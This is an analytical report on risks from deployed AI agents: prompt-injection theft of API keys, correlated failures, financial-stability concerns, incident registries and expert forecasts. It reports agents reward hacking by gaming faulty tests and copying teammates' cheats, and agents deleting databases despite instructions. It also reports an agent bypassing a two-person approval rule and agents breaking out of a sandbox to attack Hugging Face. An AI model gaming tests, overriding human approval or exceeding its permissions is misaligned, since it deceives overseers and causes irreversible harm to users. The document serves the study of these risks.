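There is much less evidence of attackers hijacking other people's agents. The clearest case involves a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial companies. According to Anthropic, the criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which then disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several providers' AI models.

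The criminal used the stolen keys to keep attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. A later campaign from the same computers used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in four days. It was intended to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that connects an application to several companies' models.

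These victims were AI businesses, not office workers whose assistants read their email. Anthropic lists OpenClaw installations among the systems that criminals attack with prompt injection, but it doesn't describe a particular victim. Researchers have shown repeatedly that they can hijack office and coding agents, so the shortage of documented harm may mean that criminals still find it easier to use stolen passwords, or that victims haven't noticed.

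Wide adoption makes hijacking more attractive because an attacker can send the same planted text to every agent. Suppose it works on one agent in 1,000, which is about the rate Anthropic measured for single attempts against its most resistant model. An attacker who reaches 100 agents has roughly a 10% chance of hijacking at least one, but an attacker who reaches 100,000 can expect to hijack about 100 with little extra work. Many of the 100 would have too few permissions to be useful, but the attacker needs only a few that can send payments or read customer records.

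The connections that companies build for agents can also have flaws. In November 2026, the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an intruder had compromised 56 customer projects through a service that let customers connect AI assistants to their accounts. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the intruder went undetected for eight days. Mittwald suspected that the intruder used AI because only seconds passed between some steps, but an ordinary script can work that fast. The case is evidence that connecting agents gives intruders new ways in, but it is weaker evidence that an agent carried out the attack.

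The FBI now warns companies that emails, invoices and customer tickets can contain hidden prompts. Any internal system that reads such material should need a person's approval before it makes payments, changes records or alters settings, according to FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here seems to mean agents like those in ARTEX, not AI that surpasses people at everything.)

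### Do defenders gain as much?

Agents can also find flaws before attackers do, watch for intruders and investigate break-ins. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic gave this as a reason to keep developing capable models. It also used Claude extensively to analyse data from the campaign. In TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said organisations should invest in "faster detection, robust controls and defensive AI".

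Defenders have several advantages. They can examine their own code and systems freely, while attackers have to work from outside without being noticed. A software company that uses an agent to find a flaw can fix it for every customer. Because agents mostly use familiar methods, ordinary precautions still stop many of their attacks, as they did in the Texas case.

But finding a flaw quickly helps defenders only if someone also fixes it quickly. A company has to test the repair to make sure it doesn't break anything else, and then each customer has to install it. An attacker can immediately start using the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

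Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. If an attacker's agent fails at 29 companies and succeeds at one, the attacker has still gained. A defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers could harm patients, so the hospital has good reason to have a person make that decision, which makes its response slower than the attack.

The FBI suggests a compromise in which software automatically revokes stolen credentials and isolates affected systems, and people review its decisions afterwards. This makes sense where a false alarm does little harm, such as when staff can restore an employee's account in minutes, but it is harder to justify for systems that can't safely stop.

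Limits on AI models can also hinder defenders. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that it can be hard to restrict harmful uses without slowing the development of defensive agents. Hugging Face got around such limits by running an open model itself, but most victims wouldn't have the skill to do that.

Reported attacks have risen, but this doesn't prove that defenders are losing, because there is no public count of the attacks that defensive agents have prevented. Large organisations with security staff can probably use agents to keep up. Small firms are worse off, because cheap agents make them worth attacking and many have nobody to run a defence.

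## Can a failure spread from one agent to many?

An attacker who sends the same hidden instructions to 100,000 agents is counting on many of them sharing a weakness. Agents that share a weakness can also fail together by accident. Even agents that don't can trigger failures in each other or pick up bad habits from each other's work. The timing of the failures may matter more than their number, because people who can handle ten failures a day may be unable to handle a thousand at once.

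### The same mistake at the same time

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a particular error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents fail each day, and days with more than 20 failures occur less than once in 500 days. But suppose all the agents run on the same model and the error depends entirely on the model, so either all of them make it or none do. Then all 1,000 agents fail together on 1% of days and none fail on the rest.

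Both cases average 10 failures a day. But if staff can repair 50 a day, they will almost never fall behind when errors are independent. When errors are shared, staff will have nothing to repair for about 100 days on average and will then need 20 days to catch up.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* each agent's chance of failing, and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). The standard deviation of the number of failures, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is:

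√[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)]

For 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3.1 with no correlation, 10.4 with a correlation of 0.01 and 31.6 with a correlation of 0.1. So a correlation far too weak to notice by comparing two agents can more than triple the variation. With independent errors, the share of agents that fail gets closer to 1% as their number grows, but with a correlation of 0.1 it typically differs from 1% by about 3 percentage points, whether there are 1,000 agents or a million.

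The most obvious reason many agents might fail together is that they share a model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, warns in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. Such a change could introduce the same error at thousands of firms at once. Agents on different models can also share a faulty tool. For example, until Railway changed its delete command, any customer's agent with the right key could have used that command to remove a database immediately.

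Ordinary software has already failed at many firms at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But the accidents at Replit and PocketOS each involved one firm's agent, so a simultaneous failure of agents at many firms is still a prediction.

### Agents that react to each other

A group of programs can also cause trouble when each one does what its owner intended. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within half an hour. The trading programs followed fixed rules, so they weren't agents in the modern sense, but they reacted to each other as agents might.

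The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a time when traders were nervous. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and their price followed the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

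High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. They found few other buyers, so they sold mostly to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though the market hadn't absorbed what it had already sold. Under the 9% rule, those 14 seconds alone could have allowed it to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

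Programs that profit from price differences between markets carried the fall from futures to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems then paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Each pause protected its firm, but together they left hardly anyone to trade with. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% higher or lower than moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

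The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard had meanwhile halted trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening, so the halt probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. The disorder in individual shares lasted several more minutes. Regulators soon approved a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares whenever their price moved 10% within five minutes.

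When a trading firm stopped its own program, the firms still trading had fewer buyers, whereas the exchange stopped everyone at once. Agents that delete files, send emails or buy goods for different companies have no equivalent of an exchange, although the provider of a shared model could cut off all the agents that use it.

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". That makes this kind of failure hard to prevent by testing, because a test of any one program would probably have found nothing wrong.

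Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents into three types: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate in a way that harms others. In one case study of collusion, profit margins at German petrol stations rose after competing stations adopted pricing software. An owner looking only at their own station would have seen a program that worked well.

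Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. They include network effects, through which a change in one agent affects many others, and destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback between trading volume and selling in 2010.

### Agents that copy each other

Agents that work together often read each other's work, so one agent's misconduct can become an example for the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

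Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits flaws in the grading to earn a passing score.

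Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A label showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission.

| What the GPT-5.6 Luna agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |

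The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example, because Vaid also told the agents in teams that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When he gave agents working alone the same information, 30 of 68 cheated. A better comparison keeps the instructions the same and adds one accepted cheat to the record. In that comparison the example still had a large effect, raising the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

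Rejecting cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, while the teammate's code shows a method that passes the test. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

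The behaviour could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and another 64 were planted to be always honest. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%.

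The planted agent can't have started all of the cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most 3% of the 191 other agents in each network, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can behave much worse in a group than alone, and that a company that tests its agents one at a time could miss this. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass, and the cheating harmed nobody. Many companies' agents may rarely encounter such a test. But impossible tasks also occur outside this study, and OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat on theirs before they attacked Hugging Face.

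### From the firm to the financial system

If one bank lends badly, the others can usually absorb the shock because they haven't all made the same loans. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that agents could weaken this protection. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

For a single firm, the expected harm from an agent can be estimated as the chance of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how far the damage extends. This adapts a formula that banks use for losses on loans. The firm can reduce each factor without help from other firms, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions.

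When many firms rely on the same model, a flaw in it exposes them all at once. Their losses no longer average out, however many firms there are, just as a million agents that tend to fail together are hardly safer than a thousand. The shared model also becomes a more attractive target for attackers.

Failures can then spread from agent to agent. Suppose each failure causes *b* further failures on average. If *b* is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of:

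1 / (1 − *b*)

That is 2 failures when *b* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *b* is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until no agents are left to affect. Small changes in *b* near 1 therefore have large effects, and separating groups of agents is valuable because it lowers *b*. In Vaid's networks, cheating grew every round on one problem and never appeared on the other, which suggests that *b* isn't a fixed property of a model.

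Banks also hold capital, a reserve of money that absorbs losses. This works because a dollar in reserve makes up for a dollar lost, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that no reserve can reverse a harm such as a leak of private records. They conclude that monitoring and backups can't remove the part of the risk that is both common to many firms and irreversible. Only prevention can remove it, either by taking the dangerous ability away from agents or by reducing dependence on one model. They also expect firms to spend too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to other firms.

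Nagaraj and Lee give a clear reason why careful firms could still form a fragile system, but they don't show how large the danger is. They chose their numbers for illustration and leave open the problem of estimating them from real data. Their result about monitoring also assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. That assumption held when a single command deleted PocketOS's database, but it may not hold for a bank that delays every large payment by an hour.

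### What financial authorities say

The Financial Stability Board warned in June 2026 that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure could make financial firms act alike, for instance by all selling during a crisis. It also warned that agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even without colluding.

The FSB's final guidance in October told firms to define clearly when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in ways that people would not.

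Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond to similar prompts in the same way (The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026)). In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control groups of agents as well as individual ones.

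Agents could speed up a bank run. If millions of savers let agents look for the safest place for their money, the agents might all react to the same bad news by withdrawing deposits within minutes. Each agent would be serving its owner well, but the bank would have much less time to raise cash than if customers had acted for themselves.

Financial firms don't yet seem to use agents in a way that could cause this. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks firms make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. In a survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

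Professional traders are sceptical too. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). Traders have an obvious interest in this being true, but their view is consistent with the survey.

The Bank of England is running experiments, including Logos, a project that puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter. It has also considered a stress test of AI's effects on finance (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)). Simulations can reveal how agents might trigger reactions in one another, but they will miss anything that depends on how real customers and firms behave.

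### Would more variety help?

A natural objection is that companies choose different models, write different prompts and grant different permissions, so one error shouldn't affect all their agents.

Using a variety of models does help in the earlier example. Suppose the 1,000 agents are divided equally among several models, and each model has a separate 1% chance per day of an error that affects all its agents. Staff can still repair 50 failures a day.

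| Number of models | Chance that at least one fails on a given day | Agents affected by one model's failure | Days to repair them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| 4 | 4% | 250 | 5 |
| 20 | 18% | 50 | 1 |

The average is still 10 failures a day. Variety makes bad days more common but much less severe, which is a good trade if people can keep up with small failures.

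But this assumes the models fail independently. If half of each model's risk came from a weakness they all shared, all 1,000 agents would still fail together about once every 200 days, however many models the firms used. Some shared weakness seems likely, since prompt injection worked against every model in Gray Swan's competition.

Vaid's results support using a mix of models in a team. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A few such agents in a team could raise the alarm, but a firm can't assume one company's models will always behave better. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

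Different prompts can also make agents on the same model behave differently. Vaid's agents with an empty record cheated far more often when their instructions included the sentence about accepted code. A failure may therefore be less likely to spread if firms write their own instructions than if they copy a supplier's template.

Giving agents different permissions limits the damage from a shared error, though it doesn't make their errors less correlated. If the same mistake leads 1,000 agents to attempt a deletion and only 50 have permission to delete anything, 50 deletions will go through and the rest will be blocked.

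Variety among agents helps least when they react to each other. The trading firms in the Flash Crash ran different programs, but many of the programs stopped trading for the same reason at almost the same time. Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents can move together even without a common model if they rely more on each other's behaviour under stress. Changing how the agents interact might fix that, but a different model wouldn't.

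Having many products doesn't guarantee variety either. The Financial Stability Board describes the supply of AI models as often highly concentrated, so agents that a bank buys from three suppliers may all run on the same model. Competition could make this worse. If one model is slightly more reliable than the others, each firm has a good reason to choose it. A firm that picks the second-best model for the sake of variety bears the whole disadvantage, while the rest of the system gets most of the benefit.

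## Does the evidence support a risk of catastrophe?

No AI agent has caused anything close to a catastrophe, so the evidence about the risk is indirect. It consists of records of smaller failures, arguments about how they could grow, and expert judgement.

### What the incident records show

The most detailed collection of incidents is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates among 602 candidates to get 487 records. They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered it. A researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak customers' data reveals a weakness but does not count as realised harm.

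In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. This is not a failure rate, because most of the other records are weaknesses that researchers went looking for. Across the full registry, the share with realised harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
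| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone found a weakness and disclosed it responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a weakness | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker are the most relevant to the argument about accidents. The share that caused harm is high partly because people rarely report accidents that hurt nobody. The 92 include 44 failures of physical autonomous machines that don't use generative AI. Generative agents acting by themselves account for 38, of which 34 caused harm.

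Safety tests can miss failures that don't involve an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. PocketOS's agent deleted a database while trying to fix a login problem, and an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do the same.

### Does autonomy make agents more harmful?

Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants and approval-gated copilots to 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

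One reason is that nobody has counted the runs that caused no harm. The registry has 32 harmful cases for fully autonomous agents and seven for assistants, but these counts can't show which are more dangerous per task. If the autonomous agents had completed a billion tasks and the assistants a million, the assistants would have been over 200 times as dangerous per task. If those task counts were reversed, the autonomous agents would have been thousands of times as dangerous.

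The records also reached the registry by different routes. Splitting them into real events and researchers' findings removes most of the pattern:

| Level of autonomy | Harm in attacks and accidents | Harm in researchers' findings | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
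| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

At every level of autonomy, real attacks and accidents usually did harm, while researchers' findings almost never did. The overall share of records involving harm differs between levels mainly because real events make up 56% of the records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave every level the same mix of record types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

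This doesn't rule out autonomy as a cause. Fully autonomous agents may have more real accidents on record because they are more dangerous, in which case adjusting for the mix would remove the effect we want to measure. Researchers may also prefer to study assistants, which more people use. Only a count of runs at each level of autonomy, including those without incidents, could settle whether autonomy increases the risk.

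The registry has other limits as evidence about catastrophe. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as an accident with one victim. The sources rarely gave enough detail for Kumar and colleagues to analyse how much money an incident cost or whether anyone could reverse the damage. Their employer also sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

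### What other collections add

A second collection compares failures at different levels of autonomy more closely. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed someone who used or encountered it. They defined agents loosely and classed 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, including a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist.

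They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the user's request or ignoring an attempt to stop the system. All 12 appeared at both low and high autonomy, but in different forms. In one failure of control at low autonomy, a German man's Alexa played music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was away, until the neighbours called the police. In another at high autonomy, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. The high-autonomy cases also included irreversible damage and harm to people who had never used the agent.

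The collection is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged, which suggests they missed over 200 in total. None of the 23 needed a new category, though, so the list of ways in which agents fail people may still be fairly complete.

A rising count of "AI incidents" is poor evidence about agents. The AI Incident Database, one of the two collections that Wang and colleagues used, had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026. But its newest entries then were mostly about people misusing technology, including two police officers who had used a licence-plate tracking system to follow partners.

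### What a catastrophe would require

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker tricked a trading agent into sending away about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. It would take about 940,000 thefts of that size to reach $100 billion.

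An accident with agents would be far more likely to become a catastrophe if the agents had permissions over critical systems, many of them failed together, the damage was irreversible, and the response came too late. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven.

Agents already have some power over systems that many people rely on. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The outage was serious, but much less so than the failure of a power grid or a national payment system would be. In finance, the Bank of England's survey found that only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. However, an operator that avoids agents could still be attacked with one,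 and the US government has reported AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure.

There is less evidence of many agents failing together. The nearest example in the taxonomy involves Lovable, a service whose agent builds apps for its users. The agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the mistake reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. This shows that agents can repeat one error across many products, but nobody has documented agents causing a similar number of organisations to lose essential services on the same day. A catastrophe might not require many agents to fail together, since a single agent with enough reach could cause one.

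Irreversible damage is well documented, but only on a small scale. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire section of the hard drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts at recovery failed. Only the owner depended on those files. A catastrophe would require a loss that society couldn't repair or replace, such as mass deaths.

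The strongest evidence is for late responses. PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds, and for months nobody at a German programming wiki noticed thousands of edits by OpenAI's agents. People also stop watching systems that usually work. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who, after months of routine Autopilot use, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip. But society has more than one chance to respond. Although OpenAI missed several warnings about its agents, Hugging Face still detected the intruder and cut it off. For a catastrophe to happen, all the people and systems that could step in would have to respond too late.

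The chance of an accident that meets all four conditions is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

- *p*₁ is the chance that agents gain permissions over critical systems.
- *p*₂ is the chance that many of them then fail together.
- *p*₃ is the chance that the resulting damage is irreversible.
- *p*₄ is the chance that nobody stops it in time.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If all four are 10%, the combined probability is one in 10,000. If all four are 50%, it is one in 16, which is 625 times as high. Two people could read the same incident reports and choose either set of numbers, because small incidents provide good evidence only about the last condition, and only for small failures.

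Multiplying separate estimates of each condition's probability would also be a mistake, because one cause can bring about several conditions. If most power companies adopted the same agent, for example, the agent would gain permissions over critical systems, and the companies would be more likely to fail at the same time.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this kind of reasoning to human extinction and other permanent outcomes. In their account, a hazardous use of AI leads to catastrophe if it has real-world effects, those effects spread, and efforts to stop them fail. For the outcome to be permanent, humanity must also fail to preserve or rebuild what it needs to recover. Each step requires its own evidence, since proof of one doesn't establish the next.

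A deleted database shows that an agent can do damage before anyone responds, but not whether humanity could recover from a much larger failure. However, blocking one path to catastrophe may leave others open. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose control without any accident, if institutions gradually handed over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. They give no probability for any of these outcomes. Detailed accounts of the steps that could lead to catastrophe are still scarce, a gap that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also tries to fill.

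### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues asked AI risk specialists to estimate how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

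They did this for two futures. In the first, governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks. In the second, they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new protections | Chance with practical protections |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
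| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive pressure was among the three risks with the highest average severity. It also had one of the largest falls between the two futures, so these experts don't think a harmful race is inevitable.

The study has no separate category for accidents involving a single agent. The closest is "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems. The study put the chance of catastrophe from these risks at 5% or more even with practical protections, as it did for every other risk it covered. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities, work on interactions among agents consistently ranked highly.

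The averages hide disagreements that appear in the experts' written comments. One expert feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another thought that multi-agent systems mostly worsen other risks, and that ordinary controls on each system would help. A third expected a growing number of narrow agents to cause many smaller failures, with real economic and social damage, rather than a single disaster.

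These percentages are probably too high to take literally. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new protections. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability. Still, it seems unlikely that many of the experts would accept a total near 85%.

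Selection may have raised the survey's estimates, because people who worry about AI are more likely to respond and each expert rated only the risks they specialise in. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with a good track record. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used stricter definitions of catastrophe, one of which required 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to.

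The experts also made their estimates before the main incidents of 2026. Seeing hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face might have raised those estimates, while seeing how little lasting damage the attack did might have lowered them. The study is best read as a sign that many informed people took the risk seriously in late 2025, not as a measurement of the risk.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

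Mitchell and colleagues think the danger is already clear enough that fully autonomous agents should not be built. They examined 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and asked how the benefits and risks for each change as people give up control. For some values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent may save more time, for example, but it may also create errors that take longer to find. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy.

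Mitchell and colleagues argue against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write any program may create a way to reach them that no developer thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from this added autonomy that would justify the danger, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems instead.

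Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war before people checked the report against other warning systems and realised it was wrong. The researchers conclude that people must be able to overrule an automated system.

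The example supports a slightly different rule, because the officers needed a separate source of information and enough time to check it, as well as the authority to say no. A person who approves an agent's actions every few seconds, using only the agent's own account of them, has the authority but lacks the time and the separate information.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that highly capable AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people could develop such a system and still keep some control over it. That answer is reasonable if keeping control has only small disadvantages, but rivals may not accept even those.

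A bigger difficulty is deciding which agents the paper's argument rules out. In its table of levels, the top level covers any agent that creates and runs new code, which includes ordinary coding agents in 2026. The written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent that stays inside its sandbox. But then a developer may not know that it has built a forbidden agent until the sandbox fails. OpenAI meant its agents to work offline, and they broke into Hugging Face. A ban on fully autonomous agents would not have stopped OpenAI, because it thought its agents were contained.

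Their broader claim that risk grows with autonomy is plausible, but it comes from reviewing products and earlier research rather than measuring harm. For the reasons above, the registry's rise from 8% to 54% doesn't confirm the claim.

### The case for contained accidents and gradual learning

Others expect agents to cause many accidents, but they expect these to stay small and people to learn from them how to prevent worse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect firms to give a system more freedom only as it proves reliable.

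Past incidents give this view some support. PocketOS and the Replit user both got their data back, and the incidents led Replit and Railway to protect their other customers better. Financial regulators also strengthened protections after the Flash Crash. If society keeps learning at this rate, the agents that run critical systems in the future may operate under much better rules than today's.

But companies don't always learn from each other's incidents. In July 2025, Replit's agent ignored a written instruction to change nothing, and the incident made news around the world. Nine months later, PocketOS was still relying on written rules that its agent could ignore. Replit had fixed its own product, but the fix didn't protect people using other companies' agents. Airlines and brokers have regulators that can respond to one firm's accident with a rule for all of them, but most firms that use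 agents have no equivalent.

Learning from accidents also requires accidents that people survive and notice. It works well for deleted databases, which are frequent, visible and usually affect only one owner, but badly for failures that are disastrous the first time they happen. A long run of minor incidents might even make such a failure worse, if firms take it as a reason to give agents wider permissions.

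### Are small incidents a warning or a reassurance?

The same incidents can be used to argue for or against a risk of catastrophe. Agents have ignored instructions and escaped sandboxes, and people alarmed by this expect the damage to grow as agents are given more permissions. Sceptics point out that none of the hundreds of recorded failures was catastrophic, and conclude that something limits the harm.

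The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If agents had completed a billion similar, independent tasks without one, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three per billion tasks. At ten billion tasks a year, that record would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 30 catastrophes annually.

We would learn more from the sizes of the incidents. Suppose 1,000 agent accidents a year cost at least $10,000 each. Accidents might become a tenth as common with each tenfold increase in cost, or only with each hundredfold increase.

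| Cost of at least | Accidents a year if large ones are rare | Accidents a year if large ones are more common |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 10 | 100 |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| $100 billion | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) | 0.3 (one in about three years) |

The two worlds have the same number of accidents over $10,000, so counting all of these can't distinguish them, but counting only the million-dollar accidents could, long before a catastrophe happened. Ten accidents a year costing $100 million each would be hard to miss, so a few years without any would favour the sceptics. This comparison assumes that the pattern continues beyond the largest accident so far and that agents' permissions stay the same. The pattern may change if firms start giving agents control of larger systems.

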